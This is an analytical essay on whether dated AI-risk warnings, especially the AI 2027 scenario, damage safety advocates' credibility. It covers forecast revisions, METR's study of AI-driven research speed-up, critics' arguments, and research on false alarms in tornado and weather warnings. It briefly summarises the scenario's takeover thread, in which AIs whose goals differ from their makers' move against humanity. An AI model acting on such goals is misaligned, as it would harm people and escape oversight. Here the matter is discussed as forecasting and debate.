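# Do early or dated AI risk warnings damage the credibility of safety advocates?

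## What AI 2027 predicted and how its authors' dates have moved

People who warn about advanced AI disagree over whether to give dates. Critics of dated warnings point to the boy who cried wolf, whose false alarms led the villagers to ignore him when a wolf came. Defenders answer that people can check and correct a dated warning, and that it is easy to put off acting on a warning without a date.

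Much of the dispute is about *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, and its title. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, founded the AI Futures Project, which produced the forecast. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting programme; Thomas Larsen; Romeo Dean; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the material to make it readable. Kokotajlo was already known for forecasting AI. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he had published a year-by-year sketch of AI up to 2026, and a fair amount of it came true.

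AI 2027 is a scenario, a detailed story of one way the future might go, which need not be the forecaster's central estimate. It begins in mid-2025 with clumsy AI assistants that can order a burrito but that few people use. A fictional company, OpenBrain, then builds the largest datacentres in the world, with its rivals three to nine months behind. During 2027, AI advances from fully automating coding to superintelligence, which means being much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. This happens through a feedback loop often called an intelligence explosion, in which AI that codes well speeds up AI research, leading to better AI that speeds up research further.

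In *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gave a slightly looser chronology, with AI passing the human level around the middle of 2027 and reaching superintelligence by early 2028. In his summary, the US government draws the AI companies into something like defence contracting, China steals the leading American model, and the two countries cut corners on safety to stay ahead of each other. Machines run most of the economy by about 2029. If their goals differ from the ones their makers intended, they could move against humanity as early as 2030. The authors wrote the "race" ending first, then added a "slowdown" ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

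AI 2027 predicted on its front page that superhuman AI would have a bigger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. It called its scenario a "best guess" about what that might look like, and said the scenario was not a recommendation and that "Our goal is predictive accuracy." It also described the scenario as one of many possible futures, and compared the task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. A reader of that page could conclude either that the authors expected these events in 2027 or that they were working through one possibility among many.

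Lifland described the method in a 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 50). On the large questions, such as timing and how far governments get involved, the team tried to follow what seemed most likely. They then had to fill in details that were each improbable on their own. He recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AIs in the story end up with.

### Modal year and median year

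"Most likely" can mean two different things when it is applied to a date, and a good deal of the later confusion about AI 2027 comes from mixing them up. Suppose a forecaster in early 2025 spreads the chances for some AI milestone like this (the numbers are invented):

| Year of arrival | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 20% | 28% |
| 2028 | 16% | 44% |
| 2029 | 12% | 56% |
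| 2030 | 10% | 66% |
| 2031–2035 | 18% | 84% |
| Later or never | 16% | 100% |

The modal year, the single year the forecaster thinks most likely, is 2027. The median year, by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the milestone has been reached, is 2029. The median is later because the distribution has a long right tail, since the milestone cannot arrive much sooner than now but can arrive much later. The forecaster can therefore call 2027 the most likely year and still give a 72% chance that the milestone will not be reached by the end of that year.

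AI 2027 kept its story in 2027 even though Kokotajlo's median forecast, which had been 2027 for most of the drafting, slipped to 2028 shortly before publication. Alexander told his readers about the change on launch day, under the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He explained that the team kept the date because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s, and Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" case. The front page mentioned only in a footnote that the team's medians were somewhat longer than 2027. The team did not add a plain note to the main text until 22 November 2025. It stated that they did not know exactly when anyone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), that 2027 had been their modal year at publication, and that their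 medians had been somewhat longer.

The charge that the authors hid their real dates is wrong. A fair criticism is that AI 2027 has the year in its title but the qualification in a footnote, which far fewer people read.

### The revisions

The dates have since moved in both directions, and the milestone being forecast has also changed, so the sequence is easy to misread. The fullest record up to January 2026 is the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. It covers AGI, which the team equates with Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), its name for AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was around 2070 in 2018 and around 2050 in early 2020. By the end of 2022 it had dropped to 2027, where it stayed until January 2025. Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 when *AI 2027* was published.

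Both men then moved their dates later. In a mid-2025 comment, Kokotajlo said he had honestly thought the timeline was that short, but now put 50% on the end of 2028, about a year later than he would have said a year earlier. He did not name a milestone, though the context suggests AGI. He gave the end of 2029 in August, "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though" in November, and December 2030 in January 2026. Lifland moved to 2033 in July 2025, citing corrections to the team's timelines model among his reasons, and to 2035 in November.

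The late-2025 dates came partly from a new simulation. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December, put full coding automation about three to five years later than the models the team had published alongside AI 2027, in large part because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before coding is fully automatic.

Newspapers reported the December model as an expert postponing his forecast for the end of humanity, and 2034 has since circulated as the new date. That is not Kokotajlo's date on the authors' own pages, which give his median for AGI, as of January 2026, as December 2030. Lifland's was January 2035, which probably helps explain the 2034 figure. According to the AI Futures Project, the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror all mistook the default display on the model's website for Kokotajlo's view, when it used Lifland's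 parameters. The same papers compared the old modal year with new median-based figures, which made the postponement look longer than it was. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. The team accepted some of the blame because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently, and it changed the default to Kokotajlo's settings.

By spring the dates were moving earlier instead of later. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published on 2 April, gave dates for a lower milestone, the Automated Coder, which is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their TED-AI medians also moved about a year and a half earlier.

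Most of their reasons were based on one measurement. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of coding tasks AI can handle, measured by how long they would take a skilled human. The forecasters had thought this length was doubling every 5.5 months. After new models and a revised version of the measurement came out, Kokotajlo put the doubling time at 4 months and Lifland at 4.5. Kokotajlo had also assumed that an Automated Coder would need to manage three-year tasks with 80% reliability, but after seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 he cut that to one year.

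In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, rather than on task length. Kokotajlo guessed that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. At that rate, uplift minus one would grow from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. His overall median, from a fuller model that weighs this method against two others, was November 2027. Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

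All of these forecasts were conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, and their ranges were very wide. Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | median 2028 (mode 2027) | median 2031 |
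| July–August 2025 | AGI | median end of 2029 | median 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | median 2030 | median 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI (as TED-AI) | median December 2030 | median January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | median mid-2028 | median mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | median November 2027 | median January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |

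The dates in each column are not all directly comparable. An Automated Coder is less capable than AGI, so part of the drop between January and April 2026 comes from the change of milestone. The forecasts themselves moved about a year and a half earlier that spring.

### The forecast of November 2026

The largest single revision came on 10 November 2026, less than three months after the August one. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will likely arrive in 2027. SAR is the milestone at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All the authors now share this forecast, whereas in August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update also puts the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Both forecasts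 assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, although the authors are calling for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

Their main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published five days earlier. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that a small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen staff and went through internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

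The forecasters inferred from this that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. (Four fifths of a doubling, on a logarithmic scale, is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) That is a much stronger claim than saying each employee gets 1.7 times as much done, since research also depends on computing power for experiments. On this one measure, reality was about five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, although in August the same team had judged progress overall to be 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

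In Kokotajlo's August version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 had a probability of less than 4%. The forecasters reported this, looked for what had gone wrong, and reached no firm conclusion. In the meantime, they made the new forecast in several ways. Most were simple extrapolations from recent progress in AI's research judgement, the speed-ups Anthropic's employees report, or the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation. These gave dates for SAR between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. They also kept the old model, which simulates many possible futures, and threw out every run that did not match a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026. Among the remaining runs, the median date for SAR was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because those runs were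 growing more slowly.

This evidence is weaker than the range of methods might suggest. Several of the methods start from figures about a single company, so they could all be wrong together, and the filtered model relies on runs that its makers had considered very unlikely three months earlier. Parts of METR's own estimate are also uncertain. On Anthropic's version of an index that merges many benchmarks, METR found progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. Attributing four fifths of that speed-up to AI, as before, gives an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.3, which would be far less surprising. Anthropic also redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check METR's judgement.

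Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists most of these limits but still considers the central finding significant. METR was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year.

The forecasters said they had published in a hurry and the modelling might contain errors, but they thought it very unlikely that any error would overturn the main conclusions. If the top of their 35–65% range is one author's own figure, that author's median for TED-AI is now before 2028. Nobody on the team had a median that early when AI 2027 came out.

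Mowshowitz (2026), who also takes short timelines seriously, agreed with the direction of the update in *Quickly, There's No Time* but put the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility. He wrote that a plan is not a good one if it assumes the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer.

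## The argument that a missed date costs credibility

If superintelligence arrives after 2027, the people who warned of it may lose some credibility. Critics of AI warnings make two complaints about timing and often conflate them. One is that a particular date, such as 2027, will pass without the predicted event. The other is that people have warned for years without giving a date, always as if disaster were imminent.

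The 2025 essay *Consider chilling out in 2028*, by Valentine, a user of the forum LessWrong, illustrates the second complaint. It compares talk of AI doom to a Shepard tone, a loop of overlapping notes that seems to rise forever. Valentine, who credits a friend with the comparison, guessed that in 2028 people would say timelines had turned out a little longer than they thought, but AGI was still just around the corner.

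Jones (2026) makes a similar criticism, mainly of people at AI companies, in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the British campaign group Pull the Plug. Jones says they described unimaginable risks as imminent five years ago, three years ago, last month and yesterday. Jones compares these warnings to Bill Gates's promise in 2004 to get rid of spam within two years, and Elon Musk's promise fifteen years ago to put a man on Mars within ten years. Jones still thinks rogue AI could build bioweapons or attack critical infrastructure, and fears that constant hyperbole makes the public suspicious of warnings about these dangers too.

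Gates and Musk gave deadlines, so people can tell that they were wrong. One of Jones's main targets is an Anthropic researcher's estimate of a 10% chance that AI kills everyone in the next ten years, and the fact that this has not happened yet is almost no evidence for or against the estimate. Jones's frustration is really with claims that are so hedged, or so open in time, that few outcomes could count against them. Dates would make such claims easier to test, so anyone who presses this complaint has a reason to want more dated warnings.

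The two complaints overlap when a forecaster keeps postponing. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, uses Musk as an example to discuss when reasonable adjustment becomes repeating the same mistake. The post offers no rule, but advises treating repeated postponement as a reason to rethink from the beginning. The record of *AI 2027* does not seem to fit this pattern so far, since Kokotajlo's median has moved earlier as well as later.

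### The argument in five steps

The complaint about dates is the more serious one for *AI 2027*. Spelled out, it has five premises:

1. Audiences hear the date as a confident prediction.
2. The date passes uneventfully.
3. Trust in the people who gave the warning then falls.
4. The loss spreads to other advocates and to the case for AI risk itself.
5. The loss is bigger than whatever the date gained.

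This report next examines whether trust falls, using research on failed warnings, and then compares the losses with the gains. There is already a fair amount of evidence on the other three premises.

### Do people hear a confident prediction?

Some of the harshest criticism of the title came from inside the AI safety movement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone, commented under his own December 2025 post, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, that he had shaken his head at how the title was "sacrificing credibility come 2027" to play the prophet. In his view, it sought short-term gains at the expense of more cooperative people. He said he had not objected at the time because he expected no effect, after years of yelling at people to stop trading timelines as if they were star signs.

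Kokotajlo was surprised, and fairly confident that the team would have chosen a different title if Yudkowsky had complained before launch. They had interviewed Yudkowsky for advice early on, when they still called the project "our scenario", but never asked him about the title. Yudkowsky said this may have been an error on his part.

Kokotajlo reported his own votes in the team's internal survey to pick the name. His first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", after "What 2026 looks like", the 2021 forecast that had made him well known. His second was "Crunchtime 2027" and his third was "What Superintelligence Looks Like". By then, discussion had persuaded him that the title should be short and include "27". In hindsight, he thought only his third choice would have been better than the name the team used. Someone reminded him that even that option came with the web address superintelligence2027.com.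 Another commenter objected that it would have suited the scenario badly, since only about seven paragraphs describe superintelligence and almost all the rest covers the events leading up to it.

A co-author replied that the team had never offered "a confident prediction", and that the website had clearly said the story's 2027 date for AGI was only plausible and roughly the most likely year. That is a fair account of the text, but the argument's first premise is about the audience. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* included the confusion over the date. The publication took the story's title to mean that AGI would exist by 2027 if trends continued, then quoted Kokotajlo's statement that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 even at publication. An OpenAI employee known as Roon answered him with "bro what". If someone who works at a leading AI company misunderstood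 the date, a reader who saw only the title and a few headlines very likely did too.

Part of the trouble was that *AI 2027* looked authoritative. A computational physicist who blogs as titotal suspected that it spread and was taken seriously because it combined a gripping story with apparently rigorous research. titotal then went through the code behind the timelines and thought it did not deserve that trust. One of its growth curves, to which each forecaster gave about 40% weight, assumed that each doubling in the length of tasks AI can handle takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the total never exceeds 45 months, however many doublings there are. The task length therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whether AI starts with tasks of fifteen minutes or a nanosecond. Lifland checked the critique for errors before titotal published it, disagreed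 with much of its philosophy, and agreed to several changes.

Lifland conceded more to another critic, who feared that by 2028 the public would put AI alignment in the same category as the failed prediction of an apocalypse in 2012. He called the concern very reasonable and wrote that the team probably should have made its uncertainty clearer, or taken the time to rewrite the story with later dates once Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. The team had expected far fewer readers than it got, so it had put most of its effort into attracting more. The critic replied that *AI 2027* already had enough disclaimers and that more would not have helped. In the critic's view, they could not undo the impression of precision given by its citations, statistics and even typography, and most people would never read far enough to find them.

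Putting the probability in the title might not have worked either. In the comments on *Consider chilling out in 2028*, one person took the real message of *AI 2027* to be about a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2027, which is still perhaps a hundred times what most people assume. Another replied that most people don't know what to do with a 10% chance of something terrible, so they round it down to "it's not going to happen" or up to a certainty. Nobody in the exchange had data on this. The rest of the evidence on the first premise is also anecdotal, but nearly all of it points the same way, so many people probably did hear a confident prediction.

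Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI who thinks the timelines in "AI 2027" were too aggressive, argued that putting a slightly later year in the title would not have solved the problem. If nobody still thinks of AI as a normal technology by the end of 2027, he said, nobody will hold the title against its authors. If AI hasn't come that far, calling the scenario "AI 2029" would have made no difference. But AI could look fairly ordinary at the end of 2027 and take off in 2028, in which case "AI 2029" would have looked much better in hindsight. Barak's test is still useful because he expects people to judge the authors by whether AI looks momentous, and to care much less whether it met a particular milestone on time.

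### Will 2027 pass uneventfully?

An uneventful year does not by itself mean that a forecast has missed its date. In the scenario, the machines turn on humanity no earlier than 2030, so everyone still being alive on 1 January 2028 would not refute any part of it.

Most people who take short timelines seriously think superintelligence will probably not arrive in 2027. The AI Futures Project's range for TED-AI before 2028 is 35–65%. Dean Valentine (2026), writing in *Cold Takes* (and not the author of the Shepard tone comparison), gives it about 20% by the end of 2027 and also considers alignment researcher Paul Christiano's 30% plausible. Mowshowitz warned against treating 2027 as the baseline, but he also thinks anyone who gives it a negligible chance is making a clear mistake. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher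 by the end of 2028. He points out that when growth is exponential, a small change in how fast it accelerates can move the date a long way.

Tadepalli (2026) makes a more detailed case for doubt in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. Tadepalli had earlier written an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings about Anthropic, but then became less comfortable with that position. Tadepalli first objects to the step from automated AI research to superintelligence. METR's evidence is about AI that does AI research. People with long timelines usually say the hard part comes afterwards, for instance in collecting data from fields outside AI research, and METR's findings at Anthropic shouldn't change their minds about that.

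Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR played down the computing power used to train models as a cause, but it did not rule out the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, doubling experimental computing power relative to its trend speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 with no extra help from AI.

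In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees used emoji to report how much the latest model sped up their own work, and by October 2026 the reported speed-up had reached 12 times. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. Tadepalli's earlier explainer had shown that a sevenfold speed-up in researchers' work would be enough to explain an overall acceleration of about 1.6 times. But in the explainer's model, a sevenfold speed-up also implies that Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers, or lose 91% of its experimental computing power, than give up its best AI. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both trades.

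OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the newest models instead of the older GPT-5.2. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up in researchers' work of about 1.3 times, and an overall acceleration of only 1.10 to 1.12 times. These figures probably understate AI's total contribution, because they leave out what GPT-5.2, already a useful assistant, added. Tadepalli also expects the true figure to be higher, though not by much.

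The last of these objections is about Google DeepMind. Many people, including Tadepalli, had dismissed it as a serious competitor because they thought OpenAI and Anthropic had better internal models that would keep them ahead. DeepMind's newest Gemini models have since caught up with its competitors' public models. That is hard to explain if a company's own AI now largely determines how fast it improves, although DeepMind's unreleased models may still be behind.

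These are good reasons to think that 2027 will end without superintelligence, but much weaker reasons to expect a quiet year. Even if extra computers explain half of the acceleration at Anthropic, its models are still improving faster than before, and AI has just proved the Riemann hypothesis. Dean Valentine warns against reading too much into that proof, because mathematics suits the way companies train these models and their abilities elsewhere remain very uneven. Still, the second premise holds in full only if the public finds 2027 dull compared with 2026. It is more likely that AI will do remarkable things that year without reaching the milestone in the forecast, and it is hard to say in advance whether audiences would count that as a false alarm.

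### Does the damage spread?

Yudkowsky's remark about more cooperative people was a complaint that whoever makes a striking forecast gets the attention, while everyone else who warns about AI shares the embarrassment if it fails. Some of those people never believed the date. In the comments on *Consider chilling out in 2028*, one participant said that most of the people they knew with reasonably short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period. Another replied that the public mostly hears about 2027, because *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that also predicted AGI by 2027, each had its own website and far more promotion. The first participant agreed, and expected many people to come away thinking that the field had confidently predicted short timelines.

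There are signs that this has happened. *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (Kaveh, 2026) calls *AI 2027* a "foundational text" in AI existential risk and tries to rebut the idea of extinction by rebutting that one scenario. But other critics choose other targets. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) found no single text that unified the AI safety community, and settled on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as the nearest thing to a canonical case.

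Logically, a missed date should do little to discredit warnings about the danger itself. If 2028 looks much like 2025, that is evidence that AI is developing more slowly than some people thought, but not much evidence about how dangerous superintelligence would be when it came. Kaveh's own objections are about the physical difficulty of hauling material around the world and coordinating a global attack without detection, and they would be just as strong or weak if the scenario were set in 2045. But audiences may not separate timing from danger so carefully, and the fourth premise holds if they don't.

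The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus thinks the damage is already considerable. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that people who called AGI imminent wanted to slow AI down but sped it up, by giving the companies free publicity and helping convince the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. He suggests this is partly why Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, pushed so hard for military use of Anthropic's models, and turned to OpenAI when Anthropic's chief executive refused to allow mass surveillance and drones without human oversight. Marcus adds that people may not believe the warnings when true AGI does arrive, as with the boy who cried wolf.

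That last sentence is the only part of his case that concerns lost credibility. Most of the harm he describes happened because powerful people believed the warnings. If he is right, his case is a serious objection to overselling AI, but it is evidence against the idea that short timelines make officials stop listening. It is also hard to know how much blame belongs to the people issuing warnings, because the companies were promoting their own products at the same time.

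The fourth premise came up again after the November forecast. Dean Valentine wrote *Cold Takes* partly to say that a miss in 2027 would not "discredit" the AI research community, and he linked that word to a post by Tamay Besiroglu, who wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* with two others. Valentine argued that a miss would harm the community no more than a 2022 post offering to bet against people with short AGI timelines had harmed the people who wrote it. He also argued that many AI safety people are not unserious for thinking superintelligence might come so soon.

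The comparison is limited because a bet offer on a specialist forum reaches a small audience that is used to people being wrong, and the people making it put up their own money. *AI 2027* had almost a million visitors in its first few weeks, many of whom probably first encountered the subject there. Dean Valentine is probably right about how fellow researchers will react, but they are the people least likely to lose trust in safety advocates over a missed date.

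### Do people who expected slow progress face the same test?

His comparison raises a question of fairness, because forecasts of slow progress have often failed. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, the thread where Yudkowsky attacked the title, one commenter recalled the 2022 forecasts of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. They expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. A 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy had already predicted runs of $1 billion by 2025. The commenter concluded that the wider world had "massively underestimated" AI progress in the 2020s.

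More recent forecasts have also underestimated the pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote that 2020 report, predicted that AI would not handle 24-hour tasks on METR's measure until the end of 2026. Early that year, *AI 157 Burn the Boats* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 14.5 hours, well ahead of her schedule, although the measurement was very noisy.

Marcus's own record is mixed. He quotes a draft from the summer of 2025 in which he called timelines of two to three years implausible. He said that language models could not reliably tell the time or follow the rules of chess, and that he saw no evidence they could outcompete human scientists at anything beyond menial work such as autocompleting code. The claim about scientists now looks wrong in mathematics. His broader prediction, that nobody would solve all the problems on his list within 24 to 36 months, extends to mid-2028 and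 may still prove correct.

Inside the AI safety world, at least, people who expected slow progress do get blamed. Yudkowsky complained in his post that Open Philanthropy's long timelines had been wrong and had determined where the money went. One participant replied that people can err in both directions, and that Cotra will deserve some credit for pushing against the shorter forecasts if AGI does not come by 2027.

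Yudkowsky held that saying "I don't know" is better than saying a lot of wrong things. The same participant doubted that he had really stuck to "I don't know". In 2017 Yudkowsky made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030, and in December 2022 he wrote that a child conceived then "may have a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, which would mean 2028. The participant took these to imply a median of 2028 to 2030. Someone who refuses to give a date can therefore still leave people with one, which is harder to check later because it has no stated probability.

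People outside the field are probably less even-handed about failed forecasts. A forecast that nothing much will happen rarely makes headlines, so few people remember it when it fails, whereas *AI 2027* has its date in its title. That may be unfair to its authors, but the harsher judgment of failed warnings gives them more reason to be careful with dates.

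## What failed warnings do to trust

The next premise is that people who heard *AI 2027* as a confident prediction will trust its authors less when the date passes. Some loss of trust would be reasonable, since a forecaster whose predictions fail deserves less attention than one whose predictions come true. How much trust the forecaster should lose depends heavily on the probability they gave, or the one the listener heard.

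### How far trust should fall

Suppose a listener can't tell whether a forecaster is calibrated, so that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, or an alarmist, whose predicted events have only a 2% chance of happening whatever the alarmist says. The listener thinks the two are equally likely. (The numbers are invented.)

If 500 calibrated forecasters and 500 alarmists each announce a 30% chance of some event this year, nothing happens for 350 of the calibrated forecasters and 490 of the alarmists. A listener who sees nothing happen should therefore lower the probability that the forecaster is calibrated from 50% to 350/840, or about 42%.

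If they all say 90% instead, nothing happens for 50 of the calibrated forecasters and still 490 of the alarmists. The listener's belief that a forecaster is calibrated then falls to 50/540, or about 9%, after a miss. In general, if the forecaster gave probability p, that belief falls to (1 − p) / ((1 − p) + 0.98).

| Probability heard | Belief in calibration if nothing happens | Belief in calibration if the event happens |
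|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42% | 94% |
| 50% | 34% | 96% |
| 70% | 23% | 97% |
| 90% | 9% | 98% |

Two people can hear the same forecast, see that the event didn't happen, and reasonably come away with very different opinions of the forecaster, depending on the probability they took from it. The AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% range for TED-AI before 2028. If TED-AI doesn't arrive by then, confidence in the forecaster should fall to 40% for someone who heard 35%, and to 26% for someone who heard 65%. It would fall to about 9% for someone who saw only the title *AI 2027* and took it to mean 90%.

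Repetition also matters. Three misses on unrelated 30% forecasts would bring belief down to 27%, even though each miss on its own is unremarkable.

### Tornado warnings

Few people do this calculation, so we have to look at how they respond in practice. Much of the evidence from outside the laboratory is about tornado warnings in the United States. About three quarters are false alarms, meaning no tornado arrives where and when forecasters said it might. Forecasters have long worried about a cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms make people trust warnings less or respond to them less.

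*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where a larger share of past warnings had been false, tornadoes killed and injured more people, other things being equal. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. The data cover casualties but not whether people heard the warnings or how they responded.

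Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, came closer to measuring behaviour by interviewing 804 people within a month of a tornado warning. The odds that people took shelter or other protective action were roughly 2% lower for each extra percentage point of false alarms in their county. Yet the same people had little idea how common false alarms were. Asked to rate their frequency from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), 65% chose 1 or 2, although in most areas over half of the warnings had been false. It is hard to see how a false alarm rate that people don't notice could wear down their trust, and Trainor and colleagues urged significant caution about the result.

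A larger study found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, ran four online surveys with 4,162 residents of the southeastern states. On average, respondents guessed that 39% of their local tornado warnings were false alarms, but the actual rate in their counties was about 87%. The actual rate did not predict whether they had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, the opposite of a cry-wolf effect.

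Lim and colleagues also asked people how they felt when a tornado didn't appear after a warning. Respondents reported much more relief and gratitude than during the warning, and no more anger. 58% agreed that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen and follow directions next time, while 38% said they would second-guess the next warning. Such answers are easy to give, and some people probably gave the one that sounded responsible.

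Beliefs about a warning system's accuracy may matter more than its actual record. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) reports a large regional survey in which people who considered the warning system inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would respond to a hypothetical warning. People's experience of real warnings, taken from records, explained only part of why they differed about the system's accuracy. This gives some support to the cry-wolf effect, though it relies on what people said they would do.

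There are also places where trust seems to have collapsed. According to *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, in Nautilus, the mayor of Carnation drove to the evacuation site each time the alarm sounded and found that nobody else was coming. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, because "I just don't trust it anymore."

Together, the tornado studies make a modest cry-wolf effect plausible but don't establish it. For AI, the most useful finding may be about blame. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen, and 35% described a warning without just cause. A few of the second group thought the forecasters had lied. If the date in an AI warning passes without the predicted event, people could react in either way, and those who already suspect AI researchers of hype will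 presumably think the warning was unjustified.

### Does it help to give a probability?

Experiments can control how often warnings are wrong. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment in which volunteers decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), 354 psychology students took part, salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000. Salting therefore pays whenever the chance of freezing is above 20%, so even excellent advice to salt will usually look unnecessary the next morning. At that threshold, 29 of 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms.

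When the researchers made the adviser warn more readily, so that 38 of 56 recommendations were false alarms, the students trusted the advice less and followed it less often. The effect was moderate. Making the adviser warn slightly less readily than was sensible gave no significant improvement. Telling students the probability of freezing increased compliance more than reducing the number of false alarms did.

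Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found something similar in a more abstract game. Students played 100 rounds, and in each they could pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens. In one version the cost was 75 tokens, so it usually made sense to take the risk and pay only when the chance of a loss was above 75%. When the forecast justified paying, students who saw the probability paid 88% of the time, while those who saw only the advice to pay did so 62% of the time.

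False alarms made students less likely to act on later warnings whether or not they had seen a probability, but in the statistical model the effect of each false alarm was over 50% larger for those who hadn't. A follow-up experiment found little evidence that explaining how the advice was worked out could replace giving the probability.

Students who lost faith in the forecasts did what they would have done anyway, so false alarms weakened only the advice to do something else. Most AI safety advocates are asking governments and companies to do something they would not otherwise do, so their advice is vulnerable to false alarms in the same way.

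These results favour numbers, but in another experiment a forecaster lost credibility even when using one. Jenkins, Harris and Lark, in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, told 291 people about a volcanologist who thought lava was unlikely to travel a certain distance, but it went further. The volcanologist lost credibility in every version, least after saying "20% likelihood" and most after saying "unlikely". The order of words and numbers also mattered, and "unlikely (20% likelihood)" did worse than the number alone. Two further experiments, with 243 and 246 people, used stories about floods and forest fires and found that a range such as 10–30% preserved credibility about as well as a single figure.

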